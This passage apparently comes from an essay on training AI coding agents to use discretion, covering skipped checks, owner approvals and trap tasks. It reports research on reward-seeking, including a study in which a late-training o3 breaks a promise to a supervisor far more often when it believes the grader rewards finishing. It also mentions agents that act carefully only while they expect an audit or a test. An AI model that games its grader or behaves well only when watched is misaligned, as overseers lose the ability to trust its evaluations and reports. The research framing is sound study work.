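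None of these experiments compared how often agents skip steps when trained on a procedure alone and when trained on the same procedure with its reasons. AgentLTL's results show that training on fixed procedures can also generalise, at least to new procedures that the agent receives in writing. It seems sensible to teach an agent the reasons for steps like reading code, where it has to decide how much to read. For approvals, it seems sensible to train the agent on firm rules, because only the owner can give approval, however well the agent understands why it is required.

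### Learning to please the grader

Whatever the developer rewards, the agent may learn to do what it thinks the grader wants, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward-hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend. A model that could cheat on its tests but decides not to, because it expects a grader to notice, is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. The same is true of an agent whose trace looks perfect but who reads checkout's code only because it expects an audit.

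Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the difference. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

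| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared in trivial coding style choices, averaged over 14 tests. More training on the same kind of task may not remove the problem, because a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores as well as one that cares about the developer's aims.

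Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* supports this prediction. This complicates training for discretion, because variety is also the usual way to stop an agent from memorising particular tasks.

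Reward-seeking isn't inevitable. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. But a developer can't assume that a new agent is free of it, and ordinary tests may not settle the question, since OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

The shop's developer could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to study skipped steps. One copy of the agent would learn from documents that graders reward speed while engineers want every check, and another copy would learn the reverse. If the first copy skipped checks far more often, the agent's care would depend on its beliefs about the grader. Random audits would then keep it careful only while it expected them.

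### A training set for discretion

A training set for discretion would need matched pairs of tasks that look equally trivial, though one is harder than it looks. The two easy-looking versions of the timeout change in the experiment proposed earlier, one with the 45-second rule and one without, would make such a pair if the agent sees exactly the same information in both before it opens checkout's code.

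Because the agent can't tell the two versions apart, it should make the same choice in both. The pair can't teach it to guess which one is dangerous. It can teach the agent that a trivial appearance is no reason to skip the reading. To learn when skipping is right, the agent also needs tasks that differ in something it can observe:

| Task | What the agent can observe | Right choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
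| Timeout change, with or without the 45-second rule | One number in a payment file | Read checkout's code |
| Timeout change in a test copy | No money moves, and the change is easy to undo | Skip the reading and record it |
| Timeout change an hour after the agent read checkout's code | Its notes from that reading, and no changes since | Skip the reading and record it |
| Timeout change that needs the owner's approval | Any of these | Ask the owner |

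The second and third rows apply only if the principal has given the agent discretion over reading. In the last row, unless the owner has waived approval, training should never reward the agent for skipping it, even if the change turns out to be safe.

The developer also has to get the proportion of training tasks with traps right. If half the training tasks contain a trap but only 3% of real ones do, the agent may learn to check everything. If training matched the real proportion, the agent would see too few traps to learn much from them. A compromise is to train on equal numbers of tasks with and without traps, but give those with traps 3% of the total weight and the others 97%, and penalize each fault according to the harm it would do in real use.

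Invented traps can contain clues, such as longer files or more carefully written requests. To look for them, the developer can train a simple classifier on what the agent sees before it decides. If the classifier correctly identifies the hidden-hard version in clearly more than half of the pairs, the agent could learn to rely on the same clues, which won't exist at a real shop.

In the hidden-hard version, the agent should earn the full reward only if it opens checkout's code and also either reports the 45-second limit or makes a change that avoids double charges. The final test should use kinds of complications that never appeared in training. For example, an agent trained on retry rules might be tested on a file that another program reads in a different time zone, or a price that one service stores in pounds and another in pence.
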